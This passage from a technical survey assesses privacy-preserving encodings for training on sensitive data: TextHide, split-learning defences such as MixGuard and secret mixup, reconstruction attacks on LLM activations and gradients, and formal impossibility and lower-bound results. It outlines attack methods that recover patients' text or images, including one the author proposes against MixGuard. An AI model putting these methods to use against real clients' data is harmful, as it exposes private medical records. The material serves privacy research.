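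TextHide's privacy tests were limited. The gradient inversion test used an image network that imitated TextHide's structure. The attack succeeded in 82 per cent of trials without a defence and never when the network mixed two inputs and applied a mask. In a second test, an attacker who had the original sentence vectors searched for the one closest to an encoding. The attacker found the right sentence 99 per cent of the time without a defence, 11 per cent with mixing alone and never with the mask. However, the search compared vectors by the angle between them. A random mask defeats that comparison by changing the signs of a vector's entries, even if everything else about the vector is intact, and the attacker never tried taking absolute values to remove the signs.

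TextHide also disguises the text too late to protect the gradients fully, because BERT processes the plain sentences first. BERT's first layer is a table with one row per token, and only the rows for tokens in the batch get non-zero gradients, since no other rows affect the result. A server that receives these gradients can therefore list the words in the batch, but not their order, without undoing any mask. Participants could prevent this by leaving the table unchanged during training.

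In *Reconstruction Attack on Instance Encoding for Language Understanding*, Xie and Hong (2021) attacked the encodings directly, much as Carlini and colleagues had attacked InstaHide. They took absolute values and trained a network to recognise encodings that share a sentence, which it did with 94 per cent accuracy. They then grouped the encodings and solved for the original vectors. The table shows the percentage of 100 sentences recovered from 5,000 encodings.

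| Dataset | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100 | 88 | 91 | 93 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 92 | 95 | 88 |

Neither a larger $k$ nor a larger pool of masks gave much more protection. But the attack recovered vectors, and Xie and Hong relied on earlier research to turn those into words. They also assumed that the attacker could obtain the private dataset without knowing which sentences had been used, and they didn't define how close a vector had to be to count as recovered. In federated learning, the attacker would see gradients instead of encodings. The attack shows that TextHide's encodings are not safe to publish, but it is weaker evidence about TextHide's intended use.

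### Split learning sends the vectors themselves

Many language models are too large to run on a hospital's own computers. In split learning, a client such as a hospital runs only the first layers and sends their output, one vector of activations per token, to a server that runs the rest. During training, the client and server also exchange gradients. In the simplest arrangement the server needs the labels to compute the error, but in a U-shaped arrangement the client also runs the last layers and keeps the labels.

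Without a defence, an attacker can recover nearly all of the text from the activations. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with random embeddings, adjusted them until the client's layers produced the observed activations, and matched each one to the token with the nearest embedding. This recovered 98 to 99.9 per cent of the tokens in conversations between patients and doctors across six Qwen3 models, including one with 30 billion parameters. The attacker needs the weights of the client's layers, which are public if the client starts from an open model.

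### Mixing that the client can undo

*The Art of Mixology*, from June 2026, proposes a defence called MixGuard for U-shaped split learning. The client runs the private text and $k-1$ other texts through its first layers and blends the results into several messages. It chooses the weights so that it can later cancel the other texts. Suppose $h$ is the private activation and $u$ comes from another text. The client might prepare

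$$q_1 = 1.5h + 0.7u, \qquad q_2 = 0.5h + 0.7u ,$$

so that $q_1 - q_2 = h$. The server could do this subtraction too, so the client first blends the messages again with a secret invertible matrix, the "blinding matrix". It draws new weights and a new matrix for every batch.

The server runs its layers on each message, and the client reverses the blinding and subtracts. The result is inexact because the server's layers aren't linear. For example, if $h = 1$, $u = 2$ and the server squares its inputs, the client gets $2.9^2 - 1.9^2 = 4.8$ instead of 1. A small "calibration" network, trained on public text, corrects the error. The client also adds noise to the gradients it sends and, for most tasks, inserts secret random tokens into its text.

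*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) avoids the approximation by outsourcing only matrix multiplications. It multiplies the activations $H$ by a secret matrix $A$, has an untrusted processor apply the weights $W$, and recovers $A^{-1}(AHW) = HW$. But the method is for running a model that is already trained, and it needs trusted hardware for all other operations.

MixGuard assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows its own layers and the general method but not the client's random choices. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B. SIP reconstructs text from activations, TAG from gradients and BiSR from both. The scores for these attacks are ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the original text appears in the same order in the reconstruction. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with MixGuard.

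| Task | Accuracy, % | SIP | TAG | BiSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 83.8 → 84.6 | 0.62 → 0.14 | 0.45 → 0.24 | 0.12 → 0.09 |
| SST-2 | 95.6 → 95.2 | 0.67 → 0.13 | 0.42 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| RTE | 87.0 → 86.6 | 0.76 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.19 | 0.23 → 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 46.9 → 45.5 | 0.76 → 0.04 | 0.74 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.11 |

Accuracy hardly changed on these tasks, though computing time tripled and the client and server exchanged five times as much data. Attackers who trained a network on imitations of MixGuard's messages scored at most 0.29.

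The privacy results are less convincing than the accuracy results. BiSR uses everything SIP uses and more, yet it scored far lower than SIP even without a defence, so its low scores against MixGuard are weak evidence that MixGuard protects privacy. SIP itself recovered much less from undefended models than the attack by Fan and colleagues did.

It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from mixing. The designers tested CoLA, where they don't use secret tokens, with the calibration network removed but the client still mixing and blinding every message. SIP's score rose from 0.14 to 0.59, close to the 0.62 without any defence, and the other three attacks they tested did about as well as on an undefended model, or better. The calibration network only processes what the server returns, so it can affect the outgoing messages only indirectly, by changing how the client's layers develop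 during training.

The algebra suggests a stronger attack that *The Art of Mixology* doesn't test. The client can recover $h$ by adding and subtracting the messages, so $h$ is always a weighted sum of what the server received. With three messages, as in the designers' tests of $k$, only three weights are unknown, however many texts the client mixes. At the first position, $h$ depends on only one token, so a server with a copy of the client's layers could compute the activation for every token in the vocabulary and check which one is a weighted sum of the three messages. A wrong token would be unlikely to fit, because each activation has about 2,000 numbers. The server could then use the same three weights to recover the rest of the text's activations. The attack should work best early in training, while the client's layers are still close to the public ones.

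### Most words leak, but few whole documents

In October 2026, Politis and Pappas tested a simpler method in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*. Their "secret mixup" uses no mask and sends $0.75h + 0.25d$ for each token, where $h$ is the private activation and $d$ is a decoy activation from earlier training data. If the two activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the private one supplies 90 per cent of the mixture's variance, so the decoy disguises it only lightly.

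The decoy also affects the gradient that comes back, so the client runs the decoy separately to estimate its gradient and subtracts it. This avoids a flaw that the same researchers had found a month earlier in Politis and Pappas (2026), *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*. There, a client mixed 32 real rows with 48 decoys but ignored the decoys when computing the error. The decoys' gradients were exactly zero, so the server could pick out the real rows every time.

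The October experiment used GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, and 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. The attacker had public weights for the client's layers and 32 public passages. It used these to learn a linear map from activations to embeddings, which produced up to 32 likely tokens at each position. The attacker then built the text from left to right, keeping the guesses whose recomputed activations matched best. The table shows the percentage of tokens and whole passages it recovered exactly.

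| Split after | Tokens, no defence | Tokens, secret mixup | Passages, no defence | Passages, secret mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 97.4 | 90.0 | 43.1 | 0.31 |
| Layer 6 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.04 |

Across all the attacks on secret mixup, token recovery ranged from 83 to 91 per cent, and whole-passage recovery never exceeded 1.48 per cent.

The cost was a rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives each actual token $x_t$ the probability $p(x_t)$, based on the tokens before it, then over $T$ tokens

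$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t)\right).$$

Secret mixup raised perplexity from about 36 to about 48 (32 per cent) with the split after layer 3, and to about 46 (27 per cent) with the split after layer 6. A perplexity of 36 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely tokens. Politis and Pappas measured these increases using a different schedule for sending data from the one they attacked, so the increases and the recovery rates don't come from exactly the same runs.

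These recovery rates are minimums, because the attackers used only the activations and did not try to remove the decoys. Without a defence, adding the gradients raised whole-passage recovery at layer 6 from 13.7 to 37.8 per cent.

### What should count as protection?

Measuring only exact recovery of documents makes secret mixup look much stronger than it is, because a passage counts as recovered only if all 32 tokens are right. If an attacker recovers each token independently with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of a perfect passage is $0.9^{32}$, or 3.4 per cent. For a message of eight tokens, it is 43 per cent. A low score can therefore reflect the length of the documents as much as the strength of the defence.

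A single position that is hard to recover can also cause an error in almost every document. Even without a defence, the attacker got the first token wrong in nearly half of the passages. In a third of those cases, the only error was a leading space, which no reader would notice.

Token recovery gives "the" the same weight as a patient's name, so Politis and Pappas also measured how many names and numbers the attacker recovered exactly. Secret mixup reduced the recovery of names from 67–97 per cent, depending on the attack, to 48–66 per cent. Recovery of numbers fell only from 98–100 per cent to 94–96 per cent.

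The study doesn't explain the difference. Names are probably harder to recover because they have more tokens, all of which must be right. An attacker who recovers each token 87 per cent of the time would recover a four-token name 57 per cent of the time. But the attacker recovered numbers more often than the average single token, which length can't explain, so the tokens in numbers must also have been easier to identify.

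The right measure of privacy depends on the harm. Preventing exact recovery has some value against verbatim copying of a manuscript. But an attacker who recovers a medical note with three or four wrong words out of 32 could still read the diagnosis, dose and date, and would recover about half of the names. Secret mixup would also fail a distinguishing test, because anyone who recovers more than 80 per cent of a passage can easily tell which of two candidates it was.

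Hospital text may be easier to recover than these figures suggest. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, ran a simpler attack on undefended GPT-2 and recovered 63 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia passages but every token in synthetic clinical notes. Real notes would probably be harder to recover because the synthetic ones followed regular templates, though radiology reports also repeat many stock phrases.

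## Must an encoding that keeps accuracy leak information?

Yes, if it counts as a leak when an attacker can do slightly better than chance at telling which of two X-rays a hospital encoded. Carlini and colleagues proved three theorems to this effect in the paper where they also broke InstaHide. The theorems don't show that an attacker can reconstruct the X-rays. Some encodings even have proofs that nobody can reconstruct the images beyond a certain average precision, though this guarantee is much weaker than that of encryption.

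The theorems are easier to compare with a single measure of the attacker's success. If the hospital encoded either X-ray A or X-ray B, the gap is the probability that the attacker answers "A" when the hospital used A, minus the probability that they answer "A" when it used B. The gap is 0 for an attacker who learns nothing and 1 for one who is always right, and it is twice the advantage $p - \tfrac12$ defined earlier. Carlini and colleagues calculate the gap in their proofs, and the numbers in their theorems must also be gaps, because some are close to 0.99 and the advantage can't exceed 0.5.

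### Telling two datasets apart

The most general theorem covers any way of encoding a whole dataset. If a network trained on the encoded data does even slightly better than chance, an attacker can sometimes tell apart two datasets that differ in a single X-ray, even if the X-rays that differ have the same diagnosis.

Formally, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be two yes-or-no questions about an X-ray, each with the answer "yes" for half of all X-rays, and neither identical nor opposite to the other. Suppose that training on $n$ encoded examples gives a classifier that is right on at least 51 per cent of plain X-rays, except with probability $\delta$. This must hold when the labels answer $c_1$ and also when every label is reversed. Then some attacker achieves a gap of at least

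$$\frac{0.99 - 2\delta}{3n}$$

on two datasets that differ in one example, whose label is the same in both. The attack takes about as long as training the network.

The proof starts with two datasets that an attacker can easily tell apart. Let $c_1$ be "has pneumonia" and $c_2$ be "has a fracture". A network trained on the encoded data recognises pneumonia if the hospital used correct pneumonia labels, and gives reversed answers if the hospital reversed all the labels before encoding. An attacker can therefore train a network on the encoded data and test it on unencoded X-rays with known diagnoses to see which dataset the hospital used.

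This is not yet an attack on privacy, because the labels themselves are different. Carlini and colleagues therefore connect the two datasets through two others:

1. All kinds of patients, with correct pneumonia labels.
2. Only patients with both conditions (labelled "yes") or neither ("no").
3. Only patients with exactly one condition, labelled "yes" if it is the fracture.
4. All kinds of patients, with reversed pneumonia labels.

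Datasets 1 and 2 both have correct pneumonia labels, datasets 2 and 3 both have correct fracture labels, and datasets 3 and 4 both have reversed pneumonia labels. The labels in each neighbouring pair therefore answer the same question. The attacker's gap between datasets 1 and 4 is at least $0.99 - 2\delta$, so at least one of the three steps from one dataset to the next accounts for at least a third of it. The hospital could make that step by replacing its $n$ X-rays one at a time with others that have the same label. At least one of these replacements accounts for at least $1/n$ of the step, which gives the bound.

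The proof tests the network on 1,000 plain X-rays, but if the network is right only 51 per cent of the time, distinguishing its accuracy from chance with 99 per cent reliability takes about 17,000. The theorem still holds, because the attacker can use more test images, and far fewer are enough if the network is more accurate.

For a hospital with 1,000 X-rays, the guaranteed gap is only 0.00033. An attacker with that gap would guess correctly 50.02 per cent of the time, which poses little practical risk to a patient. Cryptographers would still reject the encoding, because they require an attacker's advantage to shrink faster than any power of $1/n$. Real attacks may also do much better than this minimum.

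### Telling two X-rays apart

The guarantee is much stronger when the same encodings are useful for many different tasks. If networks can learn many independent facts about an X-ray from its encoding, those facts together identify the X-ray.

Suppose that there are $m$ yes-or-no questions, and that a network can learn to answer each one from encoded X-rays with an error rate of at most $q$. The questions must also be varied enough that, for any fixed list of $m$ answers, 99 per cent of X-rays disagree with at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the list. The theorem then gives an attacker with a gap of at least

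$$0.99 - \frac{q}{\gamma} .$$

The attacker trains one network per question, using X-rays that they encode themselves. They apply all $m$ networks to the unknown encoding and compare the answers with the true answers for X-ray A. If fewer than a fraction $\gamma$ disagree, they conclude that the hospital encoded A. When the hospital encoded A, the average share of wrong answers is at most $q$, so the share reaches $\gamma$ with probability at most $q/\gamma$. When it encoded an unrelated X-ray, more than a fraction $\gamma$ of the answers almost always disagree.

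With 100 independent questions, each true of half the X-rays, $\gamma$ can be 0.38. An error rate of 10 per cent then gives a gap of at least 0.73, so the attacker is right at least 86 per cent of the time. Blends of two private images allow an accuracy of about 75 per cent on a single encoding, as calculated earlier. That gives a gap of at least 0.33, so the attacker is right at least about two thirds of the time.

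A set of chest X-rays might not support 100 independent, evenly balanced questions. Carlini and colleagues instead give a mathematical example in which images are random points and each question is which side of a plane a point lies on. Their attack on InstaHide also relied on telling encodings apart, though it didn't use one network per question.

### When the encoding serves a single task

A hospital might design its encoding to keep only the information needed to diagnose pneumonia. The previous argument then fails, because networks can't learn other facts from the encodings. In the extreme case, the hospital could replace each X-ray with the word "pneumonia" or "healthy", which would reveal only the diagnosis and let a classifier achieve perfect accuracy. But to do this from the image alone, an encoder would already have to be able to diagnose pneumonia perfectly.

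The third theorem shows that this problem is general. Suppose that half of all X-rays show pneumonia and that a network classifies encoded X-rays with an error rate of at most $q$ in each class. Then, for any $\tau$ between 0 and 1, at least one of two things is true:

- An efficient attacker can distinguish the encodings of two X-rays that have the same diagnosis, with an average gap of at least $\tfrac12 - q - \tau$.
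- There is an efficient way to learn a classifier whose accuracy is at least $1 - \tau$.

To prove this, Carlini and colleagues build a second classifier. It encodes each X-ray many times, runs the network on every encoding and takes a majority vote. If the vote is nearly always right, this is the accurate classifier. If not, some X-rays must be misclassified in about half or more of their encodings. The attacker pairs one of these with another X-ray from the same class, which the network usually classifies correctly. The network's output on the hospital's encoding then helps the attacker tell which of the two X-rays it came from.

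For example, suppose the network's error rate is 10 per cent and $\tau$ is 0.05. Then either an attacker achieves a gap of at least 0.35, and so guesses right about 67 per cent of the time, or someone can build a classifier that is at least 95 per cent accurate. The construction in the proof uses about 24,000 encodings of each X-ray, which is possible but wasteful.

The theorem is most worrying for difficult tasks. If no method can diagnose pneumonia with 95 per cent accuracy, the second possibility is ruled out, and a useful encoding must let the attacker succeed. For an easy task such as recognising digits, a nearly perfect classifier already exists, so the theorem is not evidence of a leak.

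### What the theorems rule out

Together, the theorems rule out the kind of secrecy that encryption provides, under which no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues also point out that encoding can't replace secure multiparty computation. Suppose one hospital sends its encoded X-rays to a server to be combined with another hospital's. Because the server can reuse the encoded X-rays without contacting the hospital again, it could instead combine them with a dataset of its own, train a model, and repeat this with any number of other datasets. Each model could reveal something more about the first hospital's patients. Multiparty computation prevents this by requiring further messages from the hospitals.

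Carlini and colleagues say that the theorems do not rule out an encoding that resists reconstruction. An attacker might distinguish two X-rays by one small feature but be unable to recover the rest. A theorem about reconstruction would also have to define how close a copy must be to the original to count as a reconstruction, and the right definition depends on the type of data.

Nor do they rule out differential privacy at the levels used in practice. If an encoding is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, no attacker can achieve a gap larger than

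$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} ,$$

which is about $\varepsilon/2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For the dataset theorem and 1,000 X-rays, it follows that a useful encoding needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 0.0007. That is far below the values of 1 or more that developers commonly accept. Adding enough noise to each X-ray for differential privacy is itself a valid encoding under the theorems, although the noise may lower accuracy.

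Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) interpret the result more broadly in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, writing that any meaningfully strong guarantee of differential privacy is incompatible with a useful encoding. The dataset theorem doesn't support this claim, but the theorem about many tasks partly does. In the example with 100 questions and an error rate of 10 per cent, a gap of 0.73 is possible only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.8 for each encoding. An encoding that supports many tasks accurately therefore can't have a very small $\varepsilon$, but one that supports a single task with moderate accuracy might.

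### Does a secret key make a difference?

Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, who designed the PEOPL method of encoding images with secret random networks, argue that the theorems don't apply to their method. They say PEOPL is neither linear nor a form of Mixup, but the theorems don't assume either property. They also argue that the theorems "do not consider encoding schemes that use private keys".

The theorems' definition of an encoding allows any random choices that the attacker can't see, including a private key. Similarly, PEOPL assumes that the attacker knows the distribution from which the hospital draws its random network, but not which network it drew.

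The objection is still partly right, for a reason Esfahanizadeh and colleagues don't give. Under the theorems, a classifier is useful only if it works on plain images or on images encoded with new random choices. InstaHide's classifiers can do this because InstaHide makes new choices for every encoding. A PEOPL classifier works only on X-rays encoded with the same secret network as its training data. An attacker without that network can't test the classifier on a known X-ray, so the proofs don't work for PEOPL.

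Even so, a key doesn't make an encoding as secret as encryption. Suppose a hospital encodes either its real dataset or a copy with the X-rays shuffled so that they no longer match their labels. An attacker trains a classifier on half of the encodings and tests it on the other half. The classifier might be right 80 per cent of the time on the real dataset, but only half the time on the shuffled one. The attacker can therefore tell the datasets apart without the key or any original image, which good encryption would prevent.

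Esfahanizadeh and colleagues could reply that the hospital wants to reveal this. They argue that an encoding doesn't have to hide everything about the X-rays, since the task already implies some facts about them, such as that most show 24 ribs. They count as leakage only what the encodings reveal beyond the labels. By that definition, perfect privacy is possible in principle. The ideal encoder of Yala and colleagues would achieve it by replacing each X-ray with a random one of the same diagnosis. But the hospital would already need a perfect classifier to build that encoder, which is the same alternative as in the theorem about a single task.

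PEOPL uses random neural networks instead, and measures privacy by the attacker's uncertainty about the key. The measure is Shannon entropy, $H$, which counts uncertainty in bits. For example, if a key decides only whether to swap two images, the attacker is uncertain by one bit. Adding a second independent swap raises this to two bits. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues proved that applying one random encoder after another never lowers the score, which is their reason for using networks with many layers. They also showed that

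$$H(\text{key} \mid \text{published data}) = H(\text{images} \mid \text{published data}) + H(\text{key} \mid \text{images, published data}) .$$

Only the first term on the right measures how well the encoding hides the images. A hospital could increase the second term by attaching random numbers to plain X-rays, without hiding the X-rays at all. For PEOPL, the second term is close to zero, so uncertainty about the key is a fair measure of uncertainty about the images. But nobody can calculate the uncertainty about the key for a large neural network, and testing particular attacks gives only an upper limit on it.

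The second term is close to zero because someone who has the originals can recover the key. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker X-rays and their encodings in random order. The attacker matched 89 per cent of the X-rays to their encodings, then used the pairs to train a copy of the secret network. The copy's mean squared error was 0.04, compared with 0.78 for an unrelated random network. The researchers exclude such attackers by assuming that no private image is publicly available.

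An attacker who has a few X-rays along with their encodings could also make the dataset proof apply again by testing the classifier on those encodings. The key therefore helps only as long as attackers can't obtain any such pairs. Esfahanizadeh and colleagues warn that PEOPL does not guarantee privacy against all possible attackers and should not yet be used for sensitive data.

### How precisely can anyone reconstruct an image?

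The theorems leave open whether inputs can be reconstructed, so one can try to prove that an encoding prevents this. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower limit on the error of any reconstruction. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the whole encoder, including any key, knows exactly how likely every possible image is, and has unlimited computing power.

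The limit depends on how much the encoding changes when the image changes slightly. For example, suppose a single pixel $x$ is encoded as $2x$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing the encoding by 2 gives $x$ with an error of about 0.05. The Fisher information is the square of the encoding's sensitivity divided by the variance of the noise, here $2^2/0.1^2 = 400$. Its reciprocal, 0.0025, is the smallest possible mean squared error for an attacker who knows nothing else about the pixel.

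For an image with $d$ pixel values, the Fisher information is a table of $d$ by $d$ numbers:

$$I(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} J(x)^{\top} J(x) .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the encoding, and $J(x)$ contains the rate at which each of those numbers changes with each pixel. Let $\hat{x}$ be the attacker's reconstruction, and let $S$ be a similar table for what the attacker knows about images in advance. Maeng and colleagues proved that

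$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2}{d}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Tr}\, I(x)] + \mathrm{Tr}\, S} ,$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the table's diagonal. The left side is the average squared error per pixel. A large right side means that every reconstruction must be poor on average.

The proof requires smooth functions, so Maeng and colleagues used smooth approximations of operations that change abruptly, such as setting negative values to zero. They also added a little noise to the images themselves, because natural images don't have a smooth probability distribution.

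This bound is often too low because it depends only on the total amount of information. An encoding can record some aspects of an image precisely and almost ignore others. Each of its eigenvalues measures the information about one independent direction, meaning one particular pattern of pixel changes. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it doesn't show how evenly they are spread.

Hwang and colleagues derived a bound that uses all the eigenvalues:

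$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2}{d}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d}\, \mathrm{Tr}\Big( \big(\mathbb{E}[I(x)] + S\big)^{-1} \Big) .$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and the attacker has no prior knowledge, so that $S = 0$. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 100, the old bound is $2/(1 + 100)$, or about 0.02, and the new one is $\tfrac12(1/1 + 1/100) = 0.505$, about 25 times as high. The attacker can learn one direction with a squared error of 0.01 but the other only with a squared error of 1, and 0.505 is the average of the two. The old bound would be the average if the information were spread evenly over both directions. The table shows three encodings with the same total information.

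| Eigenvalues | Old bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5 and 50.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 and 100.9 | 0.02 | 5.005 |

The new bound is never lower than the old one, and the two are equal only when the encoding preserves every direction equally well.

The old bound also falls to zero without noise, even if the encoding discards most of the image. Suppose pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an encoding keeps half of the directions exactly and discards the rest. An attacker recovers the first half perfectly and can only guess the second half, with a squared error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The average error is therefore 0.02. Hwang and colleagues derived a version for this case,

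$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2}{d}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d}\, \mathrm{Tr}\Big( (U^{\top} S U)^{-1} \Big) ,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions that never affect the encoding. In this example, it gives exactly 0.02. If the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the old bound gives about 0.000002, while the new one is still about 0.02.

These bounds wouldn't show that InstaHide's mask protects anything, because they measure sensitivity to small changes. Taking the absolute value of a pixel loses its sign, but a small change in the pixel still changes the magnitude by the same amount. The bounds therefore don't account for the protection that comes from having two very different possible values for each pixel. For keyed scrambling, they apply to an attacker who already has the key, and rearranging pixels in a known order loses no information.

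### Where the new bound is loose

Hwang and colleagues compared their bounds with actual attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and images made of Gaussian noise. Their encoders were simple linear ones and the first layers of neural networks, including a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. In one attack, they searched for an image that would produce the observed encoding and used a diffusion model to assess how realistic it was. In another, they trained a neural network to turn encodings back into images.

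For Gaussian images and linear encoders, the best possible attack has an exact formula, and its error equaled the new bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack's average error fell below the bound at the settings Hwang and colleagues chose. The bound was reasonably close to the attacks' error for linear encoders with random weights. The old bound was close only when the encoding had more numbers than the image and included noise.

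The new bound was looser for deeper layers, especially in trained networks. Attackers did much worse there than the bound required, either because deep networks hide images in ways that the bound doesn't measure or because better attacks remain to be found. A hospital can't tell which is true for its own encoder, so it can rely only on the protection given by the bound.

Without noise, the bound is even looser, because it counts only directions that the encoder discards completely and treats very faintly preserved ones as fully known. In practice, estimation errors also make eigenvalues that should be zero slightly positive, so Hwang and colleagues treated every eigenvalue below 0.0001 times the largest as zero. When they raised this threshold to 0.01, some attacks had less error than the supposed minimum. A threshold of zero always gave valid but very loose bounds.

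That choice weakens the guarantee for encoders without noise. Hwang and colleagues chose 0.0001 because it gave the tightest bounds that their attacks didn't violate, and a stronger attack might violate them. They also had to estimate $S$ with a diffusion model, so the numbers calculated for real photographs are estimates, even though the theorem is exact. A consistency check showed that the estimate of $S$ was sometimes slightly wrong, though less often than with the method of Maeng and colleagues. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, each measured attack error was an average over only 16 images.

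Hwang and colleagues also derived bounds for LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity. These bounds are higher when the encoder discards the details to which LPIPS is most sensitive. No attack violated them, but they were looser than the pixel bounds. When the encoding was shorter than the image, the bounds barely changed with the encoding's length, so they were of little use to a hospital choosing how much to discard.

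The size of a bound can be hard to interpret. Hwang and colleagues suggest comparing it with the ceiling, which is the value it would have if the encoding revealed nothing at all:

$$\mathrm{RTC} = \ln \frac{\text{ceiling}}{\text{bound}} .$$

A lower ratio to ceiling (RTC) means better protection. At an RTC of 0.01, the attacker's smallest possible error is about 1 per cent below what they could achieve by guessing. CIFAR-10 reconstructions at an RTC of 0.009 showed little of the original images, but some 7s, 1s and 0s from MNIST were still recognisable at 0.005.

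The label alone nearly determines what an MNIST digit looks like. Hwang and colleagues averaged all the training images of each digit and found that the average 7 looked much like any particular 7. Identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits of information, which the encoding must preserve for the classifier to work. No accurate encoding of MNIST can therefore prevent this much reconstruction, and a method that seems to do so has probably been tested only against weak attacks. The same argument doesn't apply to images of cats, because their average doesn't look like any particular cat.

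Chest X-rays probably fall between the two. They resemble one another closely, so an attacker could produce a plausible copy from the diagnosis alone without learning anything specific to the patient. A small pixel error would then overstate the leak. A large error could also understate it, because the bounds apply to averages over pixels and patients. Even if the average error were high, an attacker could recover a fracture that covers a few pixels, or most of one unusual X-ray.

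### Guarantees for data drawn at random

A pixel error of 0.02 means little to a patient, who would find it more useful to know the probability that an attacker learns a particular fact, such as whether the patient's X-ray was in the training data. *PAC Privacy* (2022) introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy, which limits that probability directly.

*PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization* (Xiao and Devadas, 2025) defines PAC privacy through a task that must be impossible for an attacker. A hospital draws its secret data $X$ at random from a distribution $D$, processes it with a function $F$ and releases $F(X)$. The attacker knows $D$ and $F$, has unlimited computing power, and returns a guess $\tilde{X}$ after seeing the output. The guess succeeds if $\rho(\tilde{X}, X) = 1$, where $\rho$ is a rule chosen in advance. The release is $(\delta, \rho, D)$-PAC private if no attacker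 can succeed with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.

The rule can describe almost any concern. It might count a guess as successful if the guess identifies a patient in the dataset, reproduces an X-ray within a certain error or estimates someone's salary to within 1,000. For example, a hospital could select 1,000 of its 2,000 X-rays at random for training. An attacker who guesses whether a particular X-ray was selected, without seeing any output, is right half the time. The hospital might require that the output never raise the attacker's success rate above 55 per cent.

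Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, including the least favourable one. To add the right amount of noise, a developer needs to know the largest effect that changing one record could ever have, and calculating this is NP-hard for functions in general. PAC privacy needs only the typical effect. The hospital can measure it without analysing the function:

1. It draws many random datasets and runs the function on each one.
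2. It measures how much the outputs vary in each direction.
3. It chooses random noise to match, with more noise in directions that vary more.
4. It draws the dataset it will really use, runs the function, adds the noise and releases the result.

A simple case shows how much noise this can take. Information theory gives an upper limit on how far an output can raise an attacker's chances. To keep the probability of success from rising above 55 per cent when it starts at 50, it is enough for the output to carry at most 0.005 nats of information about the secret (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the output is a single number that varies between datasets with a standard deviation of $s$, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ limits the information to

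$$\frac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right) .$$

The noise must then be about ten times as large as $s$. If the hospital accepts a 75 per cent chance of success, the noise can be less than twice as large as $s$. An encoded image consists of thousands of numbers, and the information they leak can add up, so it may need much more noise than a single statistic.

The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it applies to data drawn at random. The attacker's probability of success is averaged over the datasets the hospital might have drawn, so a patient with a very rare condition could face a higher risk. The guarantee also depends on the hospital selecting the data at random and keeping the selection secret. Xiao and Devadas note that the existing limits are conservative for many complicated attacks, so hospitals may be adding more noise than they need.

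### What is possible for learnable encryption

In *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024) applied these ideas to learnable encryption. They asked whether any encoding could let others train on the encoded data while protecting both the images and the secret encoding function. Their question therefore covers keyed methods such as NeuraCrypt.

They proved that no such encoding can provide cryptographic security in the worst case if it is nontrivial and preserves the properties that make learning possible. This result goes further than the theorems of Carlini and colleagues because it considers the secret encoding function itself, and it leaves little room for the PEOPL objection. As with InstaHide, the "worst case" qualification is important. A single bad case rules out a guarantee for all data, but the encoding may still protect typical X-rays.

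Xiao and colleagues also proved that weaker guarantees are possible. They studied three common encodings: multiplying the data by a secret matrix, mixing several examples together, and rearranging the data. None of these had a formal guarantee on its own, but after adding noise, they could calculate how much the result reveals under PAC privacy.

Mixing helps here because it reduces the noise needed. If a hospital averages four unrelated X-rays, each pixel of the average varies only half as much as a pixel in one X-ray, so the hospital can halve the noise and keep the same ratio of variation to noise. Each patient's X-ray also contributes only a quarter of its original strength, and the attacker doesn't know the other three. The usual variety among those three counts as protection under PAC privacy, but not under differential privacy, whose guarantee must hold even if all the other images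 in the dataset are blank.

Mixing also weakens the classifier's signal, so it doesn't automatically improve the balance between accuracy and privacy. Xiao and colleagues report significantly better trade-offs than the best existing methods of accounting for privacy loss, both for reconstruction and for attacks that try to determine whether a particular image was in the data. They are comparing ways of calculating the privacy guarantee. A more precise calculation lets a hospital add less noise for the same protection and lose less accuracy.

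Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can give more general guarantees than their own bounds, but object that nobody has tested its limits against realistic attacks. Such tests could show how much of the noise is unnecessary and whether the random selection assumed in the proof resembles what an attacker would face in a real hospital, though they couldn't make a correct proof any stronger.

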